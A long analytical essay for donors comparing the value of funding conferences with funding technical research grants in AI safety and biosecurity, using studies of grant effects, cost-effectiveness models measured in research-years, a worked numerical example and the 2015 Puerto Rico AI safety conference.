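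The engineers in Poland met in a hotel conference room instead of an office, and the researchers had to exclude them because they ignored the instructions and showed a "notable preoccupation" with the coffee and cookies. The experiment tested a short, closely supervised task. *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation* (Horvát and Uzzi, 2022), a commentary on the paper, calls the work a first step towards finding out which ways of communicating are best for creativity.

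For a donor, the main limitation is that the experimenters chose the pairs. Conferences seem to be most useful for helping people find someone to work with, and this experiment removed that step. Surveys from EA Global suggest that online attendees make far fewer connections, but they also chose to stay at home, so the format may not explain all of the difference. It seems reasonable to conclude that an existing group can choose between proposals by video, and that travel money is better spent on meetings to think of new projects.

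### How far the results carry over

A funder of work on catastrophic risk hopes that a conference will lead someone to change career, start an organisation or warn another group before it repeats a mistake. Joint papers and citations reflect almost none of these outcomes. For example, a health official might meet the head of a sequencing laboratory at a conference and call her two years later, on the second day of an outbreak. That call could justify the whole conference, but it would not appear in any of these studies.

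The controlled studies suggest that reported connections may far outnumber later results. If the effect found in political science held at a pandemic conference for 500 people, about 12 more of them (interval 3 to 21) would write a paper with another attendee than without the conference. The same 500 people might report 5,000 connections. Many connections are useful without leading to a paper, but a donor who pays per connection has to assume some rate at which connections lead to work, and the controlled studies give no reason to assume a high one.

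The effect could be larger in a young field. A political scientist who missed the New Orleans meeting still had other conferences, department colleagues and journals that everyone in the discipline reads. Someone who works on pandemic prevention in a country with no institute for it may have none of these, so one meeting could matter much more. This argument is weaker for AI safety in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where people already share offices and meet often.

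Effects on careers are harder to predict because the number of jobs is limited. Many departments had planned to interview candidates at the New Orleans meeting, and the storm stopped those interviews too. Yet the proportion of candidates who found academic posts that year was the same as in the years before and after. Departments still had posts to fill and found other ways to fill them. The cancellation may have changed who got which job, or how well they suited it, but Campos and colleagues found no evidence of that. A conference that only helps people compete for existing posts may therefore add little to a field. None of these studies tests whether a conference can lead to new posts or fill ones that would have stayed empty.

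All of these experiments and natural experiments took place outside the catastrophic risk community. Within it, the Centre for Effective Altruism's evaluations come closest to a controlled study, but they have no comparison group of similar people who did not attend. Organisers could create one by admitting borderline applicants by lottery, though a single conference might be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in political science, they would need to follow well over 3,000 people in each group, and all the EA Globals of 2024 together had 2,870 attendees.

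## What a technical research grant buys

The laboratory that wants to build the sewage sensor can say in its proposal what it will deliver, by when and at what price. A donor can therefore check its grant more easily than the conference's, but the grant is not obviously better value, because a laboratory can deliver what it promised and still change very little.

### From proposal to payment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, an open call for proposals, in July 2025 with money from other governments, AI companies and philanthropies. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on deliverables and dates, and 200 on the budget. Reviewers asked whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, new and likely to be used, and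 whether the team could carry it out.

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the programme. A panel independent of the sponsors judged the final versions, which was sensible because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will want it to succeed.

The call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The timetable allowed one week between the closing date and the first results. If the institute kept to it, it could have given most proposals only a quick reading.

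A grant can cover salaries, running costs and computing. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. This protects the funder, but grantees have to pay their staff before the money arrives. A university can easily do that, but a new nonprofit may not be able to, so the institute will consider paying in advance in exceptional cases.

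Universities also charge for buildings and administration. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* (2025) examined 5,143 grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health and found an average charge of 47.9% on top of direct research costs. At that rate, $338,000 of a $500,000 grant would go to the sewage sensor and $162,000 to the university. Many charities pay a lower rate, so the foundation should ask which rate applies before it compares the laboratory's budget with the conference's.

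Some funders invite applicants instead. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the nonprofit had $12m from Open Philanthropy to give away but could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more. Nomination saves reviewers time, but it misses good people whom no nominator knows. The 2020 survey of promising careers missed people in a similar way.

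Funders can also move faster than the institute did. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10m for an institute 12 days after first talking to its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. His institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

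### From a few hundred dollars to $160m

Grants for technical work on AI safety differ in size by a factor of more than 100,000.

| Programme | Size of grant | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's rapid grants | about $650 on average | Mostly computing for small experiments |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants | up to $50,000 in credits | Up to six months of work, mainly on open-weight models |
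| The Alignment Project | typically £50,000 to £1m | A defined research project |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and a team |
| Project Tailwind, seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months to launch and expand an organisation |
| Project Tailwind, scale | $20m to $200m or more | A large new organisation, or the growth of a proven one |

The average for BlueDot comes from *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, which reports 77 grants totalling just over that sum. Most went to people on BlueDot's courses who wanted to run a small test or repeat a published result.

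Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives its safety research grants as credits for Tinker, its service for further training existing models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits don't pay a salary, so a $50,000 award is useful only to someone whose salary another funder already covers. According to the company's application page, applicants needed only a one-page summary and CVs, and the company planned to decide within a week of the 25 September deadline.

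The Alignment Project has awarded over £27m, or about £450,000 a project. It is closed to new applicants. The institute had said a second round would open in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year and that the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find founders. Coefficient calls talent "the bottleneck to progress" in *Project Tailwind* and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The amounts in the table come from Tailwind's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A pre-seed grant may pay for research, but Coefficient is also paying to find out whether the founder can build a team. The grant still serves Tailwind's purpose if the research comes to nothing but the founder starts a good organisation on another idea a year later.

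Coefficient's largest grants are even less tied to a defined project. It has approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is more than four times the total the Alignment Project has awarded. Coefficient's technical AI safety, security and field-building teams committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and they expect to pass $1bn in 2026. An outside donor with $500,000 will change little at that scale, so a single project that needs $300,000 is a more realistic target.

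### The case for a narrow grant

One project Thinking Machines suggests is to train a model to defend computer systems, then measure how much better it has become at both defence and attack. A reviewer can tell beforehand whether the experiment would answer the question, and anyone with the model and the data can repeat it. A negative result is also useful, because other researchers learn that one way of making open models safer doesn't work.

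Narrow grants appeal to donors mainly because they know who is responsible for the work, and experts can judge its quality without surveying participants. The result also keeps its value if nobody new joins the field. For example, people already in the field can use a working virus sensor, whereas a conference for students has mostly failed if none of them changes career.

The donor can check the work more easily than its effect, though. From a milestone report, the donor can confirm that the laboratory built the sensor and that it found a test virus in sewage, but not that it will shorten a future pandemic. Coefficient warns Tailwind's applicants that they may spend years on an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure". Funders of technical work rely on a series of assumptions about how a result will reduce the risk, just as funders of conferences rely on assumptions about how a conversation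 will affect someone's career. Research often requires fewer assumptions, and a specialist can test the first one.

### What the money adds

The best-known test of a research grant's effect uses applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. Reviewers score each proposal, and the agency mostly funds the best scores until the money runs out. Scientists just either side of the cutoff are much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. The agency sometimes funds proposals out of order, so *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) uses a proposal's position relative to the cutoff, which the agency's later choices can't affect, to predict who got the money.

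"The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" studied all applications for the National Institutes of Health's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7m led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase on the 14 or so papers a scientist would have published without it.

The $1.7m figure may overstate the cost of a paper, because the 7% is the grant's effect on the applicant, and its effect on science as a whole could be much larger. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect on applicants is small because scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. A funder who replaces the grant has less to give to someone else, whom the study doesn't track. A count of papers also misses any improvement in their quality.

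The result is still a warning for donors. Scientists near the funding line are the ones an agency would fund next, so the estimate applies to marginal grants, the kind relevant to a donor.

Smaller studies had mixed results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) compared winners and losers of a Russian competition in medicine and found no difference in later papers or citations. It also reviewed similar studies, one of which credited a physics grant with six additional papers per person. None of the studies was a randomised trial. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) found that better-funded researchers in Canada had more impact, but that grant size accounted for at most 28% of the differences in impact. This is a correlation, and good researchers attract money, so even 28% may overstate the effect of funding.

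Catastrophic risk research has fewer funders than medicine, so a rejected applicant is probably less likely to find another funder, though it is hard to be sure in any particular case. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of AI safety funding, describes applicants who send nearly the same form to five funders. Outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or "desperately needs $30K to survive another quarter".

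The foundation can ask the laboratory where else it has applied and what it will do if the foundation turns it down. If the head of the laboratory says work on the sensor would continue more slowly with money from another project, the grant would get the sensor finished sooner. But if the engineer would leave when her contract ends in March, the sensor depends on the grant.

The 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would be another good place to look. Specialists picked them from more than 800 and helped improve them, and a donor would know that at least one large funder had turned them down. The panel may have had good reasons, so the donor should ask for its comments. Some applicants will also have found other funding since.

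### Funding people or funding projects

A donor can pay a scientist for a defined project or for several years of whatever research she thinks best. The strongest evidence for the second option comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. In the years studied, the institute appointed biologists for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health were usually shorter, paid for a project described in advance, and were hard to renew after a failure.

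Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (*Incentives and Creativity*, 2011) compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on NIH grants. They weighted the two groups so that their earlier records matched, then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments. The investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1% of the literature. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The increases at both extremes fit the idea that they were taking more risks.

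The institute chose its investigators and may have noticed promise that publication records don't show, which matching can't correct for. The investigators also had generous and secure funding, so some of the gains may come from the money rather than the freedom. And they were already among the best young biologists in the country, so the study is weak evidence for giving the same freedom to someone without a record.

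A more recent study, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, suggests that the freedom itself matters less. It offered American academics hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without tenure, and the effects were generally small. Academics might respond differently to real grants. But if the study is right, the Hughes institute's success owes more to its choice of researchers than to the terms of its funding.

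For the sewage sensor, the argument for flexibility is more practical. If another group publishes a cheaper method six months into the project, a laboratory under a strict milestone contract will keep building the old sensor to get the next payment. The foundation could avoid this waste, and keep most of the accountability, by letting the laboratory propose new milestones once or twice.

### Paying scientists to change topic

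Research grants can also bring new people into the field. If the foundation offers money for pandemic sensors, an engineer who has spent ten years on sensors for oil pipelines may apply, and she may stay in the field.

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets aside about $2–3m for research on a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours, as he explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). He looked at which scientists applied for this money and how far the topic was from their previous work. According to the draft abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which he calls a "qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1m a year.

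The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), still concludes that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes a lot of money. It also finds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive, which may more than make up for the additional cost.

The Alignment Project seems to have attracted outsiders for much less. Its grantees include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist with a method for making AI training more predictable. Awards were not normally meant to exceed £1m, and most projects involve several people.

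These results are compatible. Myers estimated what it takes to get scientists to change research direction when they would rather not. An open call with 800 applicants for 60 places can attract people who were already curious and needed only a reason to begin. Bergemann and Morris are also applying familiar tools to a new subject, which is a much smaller change than learning a new field. A donor who wants to attract outsiders should therefore advertise the problem widely and describe it so that they can see where their own methods fit. This is likely to cost less than offering a reluctant professor a very large sum to switch.

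Nobody knows yet how many of these people will stay. If an economist works on AI for two years and then goes back to studying auctions, the grant has paid for two years of research but hasn't added a long-term researcher to the field. A grant is more likely to do so if it also pays for doctoral students, who are still choosing what to specialise in. Funders have sometimes combined meetings with research grants, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015 when it followed a conference with grants.

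### Where the next grant may disappoint

A few projects probably account for most of the value of technical research, as a few attendees do for conferences. Suppose one project in 20 produces something many other people use. A donor who funds a single project has a 5% chance of backing a success, while a fund with 60 projects has about a 95% chance of backing at least one. The expected return per dollar is the same, but the donor who funds one project will learn almost nothing from the outcome, because a good choice and a bad one will usually look alike. Donors who pool their money at least learn whether the selection method works.

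Good proposals can also run out. At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, funding the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down would have cost about £18m. With another £27m, the last £9m would have gone to proposals that reviewers had left off the shortlist. Some of those may have been excellent, particularly if the first reading was hurried, but on average they should be weaker.

Coefficient says that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for talent. Higher pay can bring an engineer into the field from an AI company, but if it attracts her from another safety nonprofit, donors pay more for the same work.

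Finally, somebody has to use the result. An accurate sewage sensor is useful only if a city installs it, a technician checks the alarms and an official is willing to act on one. The Alignment Project asks applicants how their findings will reach the people who need them, and several AI companies that could apply the research help fund the project. The foundation could go further and ask the laboratory to find a water utility that agrees to test the sensor before the grant begins. If no utility is interested, the foundation will have learned something important from a few phone calls. The people who run water systems may not know they need a sensor, in which case the laboratory should find out why before it spends two years building one.

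## Comparing the two in one unit, with a worked example

A conference organiser can report a cost per connection, and a laboratory can report papers or a working device, such as a virus sensor. A donor can't compare these results, because nobody knows how many connections a sensor is worth. To choose between the two grants, the donor needs to measure the results of both in the same unit.

Reduction in catastrophic risk would be the most direct unit, but estimating it takes a lot of guesswork. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by an American undergraduate choosing a career, describes a calculator that uses the chance of an AI catastrophe, when advanced AI will arrive, the number of people at stake and the share of the risk that each doubling of safety research removes. With the default settings, one new researcher does as much good each year as a $5.1m donation to GiveWell's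 top charities. Assuming a lower chance of catastrophe and less effective research reduces the figure to about $1m. The author found no measurement of how much research reduces the risk, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

A donor choosing between two grants in the same field can leave most of those guesses out. If safety research turns out to be worth half as much as expected, a conference that produces researchers and a grant that pays a researcher both lose half their value, so the better choice stays the same. The donor can therefore compare the grants by how much research each adds, measured in *research-years*. A research-year is one year of full-time work by a typical researcher in the field.

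Some funders make similar estimates. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates for grants ranging from technical research to policy, according to someone who works there, writing in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a forum discussion from September 2025. Bergal, at Coefficient Giving, relied on intuition instead.

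### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed public attempt is from July 2023, when modellers working for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published estimates for several field-building programmes, including some of the Center's own. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains the method. The unit is the quality-adjusted research-year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

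For each participant in a programme, the modellers calculated

QARYs = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) · *r*(*t*) · *p*(*t*) · *d*(*t*) · *s*(*t*) d*t*

where *t* is the number of years from now and

- *S* is the value of an hour from this type of researcher relative to an hour from a research scientist (1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student)
- *A* is ability relative to the average in machine learning
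- *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research
- *r* is the relevance of the topic, with adversarial robustness at 1
- *p* is productivity relative to the person's own peak
- *d* is the discount for time, which makes research 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed
- *s* is the chance that the person still works in AI.

They did the calculation twice, once with the programme and once without it. They added up the difference across all participants to get the benefit, then divided that by the cost in millions of dollars to get QARYs per $1m.

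In the modellers' simplest example, $200,000 pays for a programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and, if so, works from year 2 to year 60. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. If we ignore productivity, time and dropping out, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1m.

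The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
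| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Direct funding for one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Direct funding for one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

One commenter asked how a single scientist could do 84 years of research in one year. The modellers had assumed that the funder would find someone ten times as able as the average, and that this person would study trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI model), which the Center considered ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100 QARYs, and adjustments for time and productivity reduce that to 84. The doctoral student has the same ability and topic, but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half of peak productivity and does much of the work several years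 from now. Another commenter found every ability set to 1 in the published code and asked where the tenfold figure came from.

The result for the social event is harder to believe. The event reached roughly 350 people at about $15 per participant, so each of them added more than 0.4 QARYs on average, and the modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. They assumed that attendees' research became very slightly more relevant and stayed that way for years. Since a professor counts as ten scientists, a change of 0.05 in the relevance of her work adds half a QARY a year. The modellers estimated the size of the change by asking practitioners what they believed, a method the modellers did not consider robust. Controlled studies of meetings give no reason to expect such a large effect from an evening of conversation. A donor also could not spend $1m this way, since it would take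 about 190 such events.

A topic's relevance affects the results of these models more than anything else. The modellers imagined a second competition, with $15,000 less prize money and a topic that the Center considered 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It scored 9,900 QARYs per $1m, 25 times the real competition's score, and most of the gain came from the Center's opinion of the topic. According to the modellers, a programme's result could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics are relevant.

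The discount for time also has a large effect. At 20% a year, one research-year today is worth about six research-years eight years from now, which is roughly when a current third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate. The modellers discounted later research because they thought early researchers have more influence on a young field. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year, because better AI models would be available to study, would value a research-year today at less than a quarter of one eight years from now. Discounting, together with the adjustments for productivity and people leaving AI, cut the Atlas Fellowship's result from 340 QARYs per $1m to 4.7. Changing the discount rate could move the student group from first place among the four student programmes to joint last.

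The modellers said they had put in most of the assumptions "second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them to make them consistent with one another and to reflect the views of the Center's staff and outside practitioners. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship had been too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme.

A donor can still use the method to ask the same questions about every programme: how many people it reaches, what they would otherwise have done, and when and for how long they will work. But the 2023 results shouldn't be used to calculate how much impact a donation would buy.

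### Later estimates

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) examined the careers of people who had attended AI Safety Camp, which puts participants into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and two directors of the firm that carried it out, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

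They also ran a survey, in which four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal only for those four, that is 1.6% of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5–10%. At that rate, a camp with about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year would produce new researchers at a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 each, most plausibly $12,000 to $30,000. Paying an existing researcher cost about $80,000 a year, judging by the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Holton and Yagudin tentatively concluded that creating new researchers this way did slightly more good than funding a typical project. But the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the eight would have entered the field anyway.

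Readers of the assessment asked how it compared with the Center's figures. The assessment's side replied with an estimate of 333 QARYs per $1m, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of work. Another commenter objected that at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years of work today, and that the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. These changes lowered the estimate to about 75, and it would halve if recruits took three years to get started. Even 75 isn't comparable with the Center's 170 for funding a scientist, because the Center's figure includes a hundredfold bonus for the scientist's ability and topic, and the estimate for the camp's recruits includes no such bonus.

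MATS replied that it mostly speeds up people who might have entered AI safety anyway, which a count of new researchers leaves out. It also rejected the choice between $80,000 for an existing researcher and the $40,000 that Holton and Yagudin used as a round figure for a new one. Good independent researchers have to be trained before anyone can fund them, and in its view the field was shorter of mentors than of money. MATS has an interest in this argument, but it is right that training and research funding need each other, so a donor should compare what extra money for each would achieve.

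The most recent estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, which credits BlueDot Impact with nearly 100 careers. That number can't be converted into research-years per dollar without a budget and an estimate of how long those careers will last.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is invented. A donor has $600,000, enough for a three-day conference for 400 people at $1,500 each or for four research-years at $150,000 each.

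Suppose that 1% of the conference's attendees enter the field, half of them because of the event. They stay for three years each and are 0.8 times as productive as a typical researcher. A further factor of 0.7 allows for the time they take to start, since work done after the critical date counts for nothing. The conference then produces

400 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 3.36 research-years.

Another 80 attendees already work in the field, and each loses three days of research. That is 240 working days, or about one research-year, and subtracting it leaves 2.36 research-years.

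The grant pays for four research-years, but another funder might have paid for the same work. If there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have, the grant adds

4 × 0.6 = 2.4 research-years.

The two options come out about equal, and the numbers are too rough to separate them. This result depends on the assumption that four people out of 400 enter the field.

| Entry rate | Research-years from the conference | Research-years from the grant |
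|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.36 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 5.72 | 2.4 |

At half the assumed entry rate, the grant is three and a half times as good as the conference, and at double the rate, the conference is more than twice as good as the grant. The conference's result changes proportionally more than the entry rate because the lost research-year stays the same.

The break-even rate is the rate at which the two grants produce the same amount. The conference has to match the grant's 2.4 research-years and also make up for the one it costs in researchers' time, so

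break-even rate = (2.4 + 1) ÷ (400 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 3.4 ÷ 336 = 1.01%.

The donor therefore needs to believe that slightly more than four attendees will enter the field. If fewer than about 0.3% of attendees do, or 1.2 people, the conference takes up more research time than it creates.

No controlled study has measured an entry rate for conferences. AI Safety Camp's 5–10% counts only people whose careers it plausibly changed, so the comparable figure for the hypothetical conference is 0.5%. The camp's participants spent weeks on a research project with a mentor, so three days of talks and meetings would probably have much less effect, but how much less is a guess. The Centre for Effective Altruism's study of its own events suggests a higher figure. It estimates $24,000 for the equivalent of one additional job, at which rate $600,000 would buy the equivalent of 25 jobs rather than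 two. But that estimate depends on attendees' own guesses and Base's points scale.

Running the conference once wouldn't settle the question either. If the true rate is 1%, there is about a one in four chance that two or fewer of the 400 will enter, giving an observed rate of 0.5% or less.

### The other inputs

The donor can check some of the other inputs before deciding, and several of them matter nearly as much as the entry rate.

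| Changed input | Conference | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants stay for ten years instead of three | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| Entrants are 0.43 times as productive instead of 0.8 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| A research-year costs $80,000 instead of $150,000 | 2.36 | 4.5 |
| The chance that nobody else would fund the work is 30% instead of 60% | 2.36 | 1.2 |

The productivity figure of 0.43 comes from *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, which rates a new graduate at 0.3 of the average researcher for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two. The 0.3 is based on Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of academics wrote 15% of the publications. Those academics were tenured, so their record is weak evidence about graduates in AI safety, but it is a fair reason to doubt 0.8 for a student conference. A conference for experienced engineers could justify 0.8 or more.

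The assumption that half of the entrants came because of the event doesn't account for whether someone else would have done the same job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* points out that a newcomer to a heavily contested role can add less than it seems. If both extra entrants add nothing for this reason, the conference's total falls to minus one research-year.

However, the calculation leaves out the benefit of getting people into research sooner, which MATS considers a large part of its own effect. Two of the four entrants would have come without the conference. If the conference brought each of them in six months sooner, it added another 0.56 research-years after the same adjustments for productivity and delay, which puts it ahead of the grant.

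The estimate that attendees lose 1 research-year could be too high or too low. Travel might take another two days, which would raise the loss to about 1.7 research-years. But a researcher who spends three days discussing her work with the right people hasn't lost all of that time. The organisers could also reduce the loss to a quarter of a research-year by inviting 20 researchers instead of 80, though newcomers would then have fewer people to meet, which might lower the entry rate.

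### Who pays the new researchers

The grant includes a researcher's salary, but the cost of the conference leaves out salaries for the two researchers it produces. At $150,000 a year each, three years of their work will cost $900,000, one and a half times as much as the conference itself.

Whether the donor should count this depends on what the $900,000 would have done otherwise. If an AI company or a government hires the two entrants, catastrophic risk donors pay nothing. Holton and Yagudin call such research "free" to the organisation that paid for the recruitment. The cost is also small if philanthropists pay the salaries but have more money than good people to spend it on, because the money would otherwise have funded weak projects or stayed in an account. The grant is also less valuable when money is plentiful, since another funder is more likely to pay for the same work. If the chance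 that nobody else would fund that work falls from 60% to 30%, the conference produces about twice as much as the grant.

The answer changes when money is scarce. Suppose the salaries come out of a fixed pool that would otherwise pay for research grants like the one in the example. The conference and the salaries together cost $1.5m and produce 2.36 research-years, while $1.5m of research grants would produce 6.

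With these inputs, no entry rate would make community building produce as much research as grants for the same money. Raising the entry rate to 2% gives four extra entrants and a total cost of $2.4m for 5.72 research-years, compared with 9.6 from grants. A year's salary for a new entrant buys 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 research-years, while the same money spent on the research grant buys 0.6, so each hire would produce slightly less research than a grant of the same size even if recruiting cost nothing.

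Most donors will be somewhere between these extremes. At an entry rate of 2%, the conference stays ahead of the grant as long as less than about 46% of the money for the new salaries would otherwise have paid for similar research. A donor could estimate that share by asking who employs the people who entered the field after earlier events. Leaving the salaries out of the calculation is reasonable if most of those people went to AI companies and government institutes, but not if most applied to the same two or three foundations.

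One commenter on Holton and Yagudin's assessment pointed out that when a new researcher wins a grant, the proposal that loses out is the weakest one the funder would otherwise have accepted, not the second best. The charge for salaries should therefore reflect the value of that weakest proposal, which is probably below average.

The salaries also have to be paid later than the conference. In AI safety, money could be scarce when a donor funds the conference but plentiful when its recruits need jobs, because people newly rich from AI companies may have started donating to the field by then. A donor in biosecurity has less reason to expect such an increase in funding.

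### What research-years leave out

The modellers at the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that their unit does not count the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A research-year leaves out the same work. The work on an AI liability bill that followed the 2024 Bay Area conference would count as zero research-years, even if the bill passed. A conference for officials will nearly always score lower than a research grant when both are measured in research-years, so a donor who wants to influence policy needs a different unit.

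Some of the benefits of coordination can be counted in hours of work. Stopping one researcher from duplicating a six-month study would be enough to break the tie in the example. But when several laboratories agree to share data during an outbreak, the benefit is a faster response, which hours of work don't measure.

The unit also counts every year of research equally, although a few people and projects probably account for most of the value. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that Ryan Kidd of MATS met many of his future colleagues at a 2022 workshop on AI risk in Berkeley. He had already been through a MATS pilot programme, so an entry rate would probably not count him. The workshop may have contributed something to an organisation that has since trained hundreds of researchers, or he may have ended up there anyway.

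Research grants bring people into the field too, and the four research-years in the example include none of that.

A donor can add rare successes to the calculation, though the numbers will be even less certain than the entry rate. Suppose one conference in 20 leads to a new organisation that would not otherwise exist and that adds 50 research-years. This adds an average of 2.5 research-years per conference, which more than doubles the conference's total. If one research grant in 20 produces a tool that saves other researchers 50 years of work, and the same 60% applies, the grant gains an average of 1.5 research-years. A donor who includes one of these has to include the other, or the result will favour the kind of grant whose successes the donor thought of first.

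## Grants that combine a meeting with research money

The foundation with $500,000 could combine its two proposals by holding a smaller meeting and keeping most of the money for research that comes out of it. Some funders hold a conference to work out what a field should study, then invite anyone to propose projects. Others bring scientists together for a few days, let them form teams, and give small grants to the best teams. A funder can also skip the event and offer researchers a grant and a desk among people who work on related problems.

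All of these grants are meant to address the same problem, which is that people often leave a meeting with plans but no money to carry them out. The researchers who ran the Innovation Labs trial suspected this had happened to the teams that formed there.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The best-known example in AI safety began on 2 January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation less than a year old, brought about 80 people to San Juan for a long weekend. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as identifying research directions that would help people benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. DeepMind's founders and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook helped to organise it. No journalists attended, and participants needed permission to repeat what a speaker had said. On both full days, the programme left more than two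 hours after lunch for free time and small discussions on the beach.

Elon Musk spoke in the Sunday evening session. Eleven days later the institute announced that he would give it $10m for a research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the announcement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He was referring to an open letter that many of them had signed.

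It is hard to say how much the conference contributed to the gift. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had supported the event, noted that the gift followed Musk's attendance. But CSER (2015) also calls him one of its advisers, so he was already interested in the subject. Even a small contribution to the gift would have justified the conference. At $2,500 a head, 80 people would cost $200,000, and raising the chance of a $10m gift by two percentage points would be worth that much in expectation. But this conference is unusually well known, and most conferences don't have a billionaire attending, so the same estimate may not apply to others.

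### The grant round

The institute set aside $6m of Musk's money for a first round and published a list of research priorities with the call. Applicants sent a short proposal, and those who passed the first review had until mid-May to write a full one. A panel met in late June and the institute named the winners on 1 July, with the first payments due in September, eight months after the conference. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, reported almost 300 proposals and 37 winning teams, who would share about $7m over three years. (The institute's later summary of the programme gives $6.5m.)

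Several winners had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, including Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Heather Roff. But the call drew more than three times as many proposals as the meeting had guests, so it reached well beyond the people the institute had invited.

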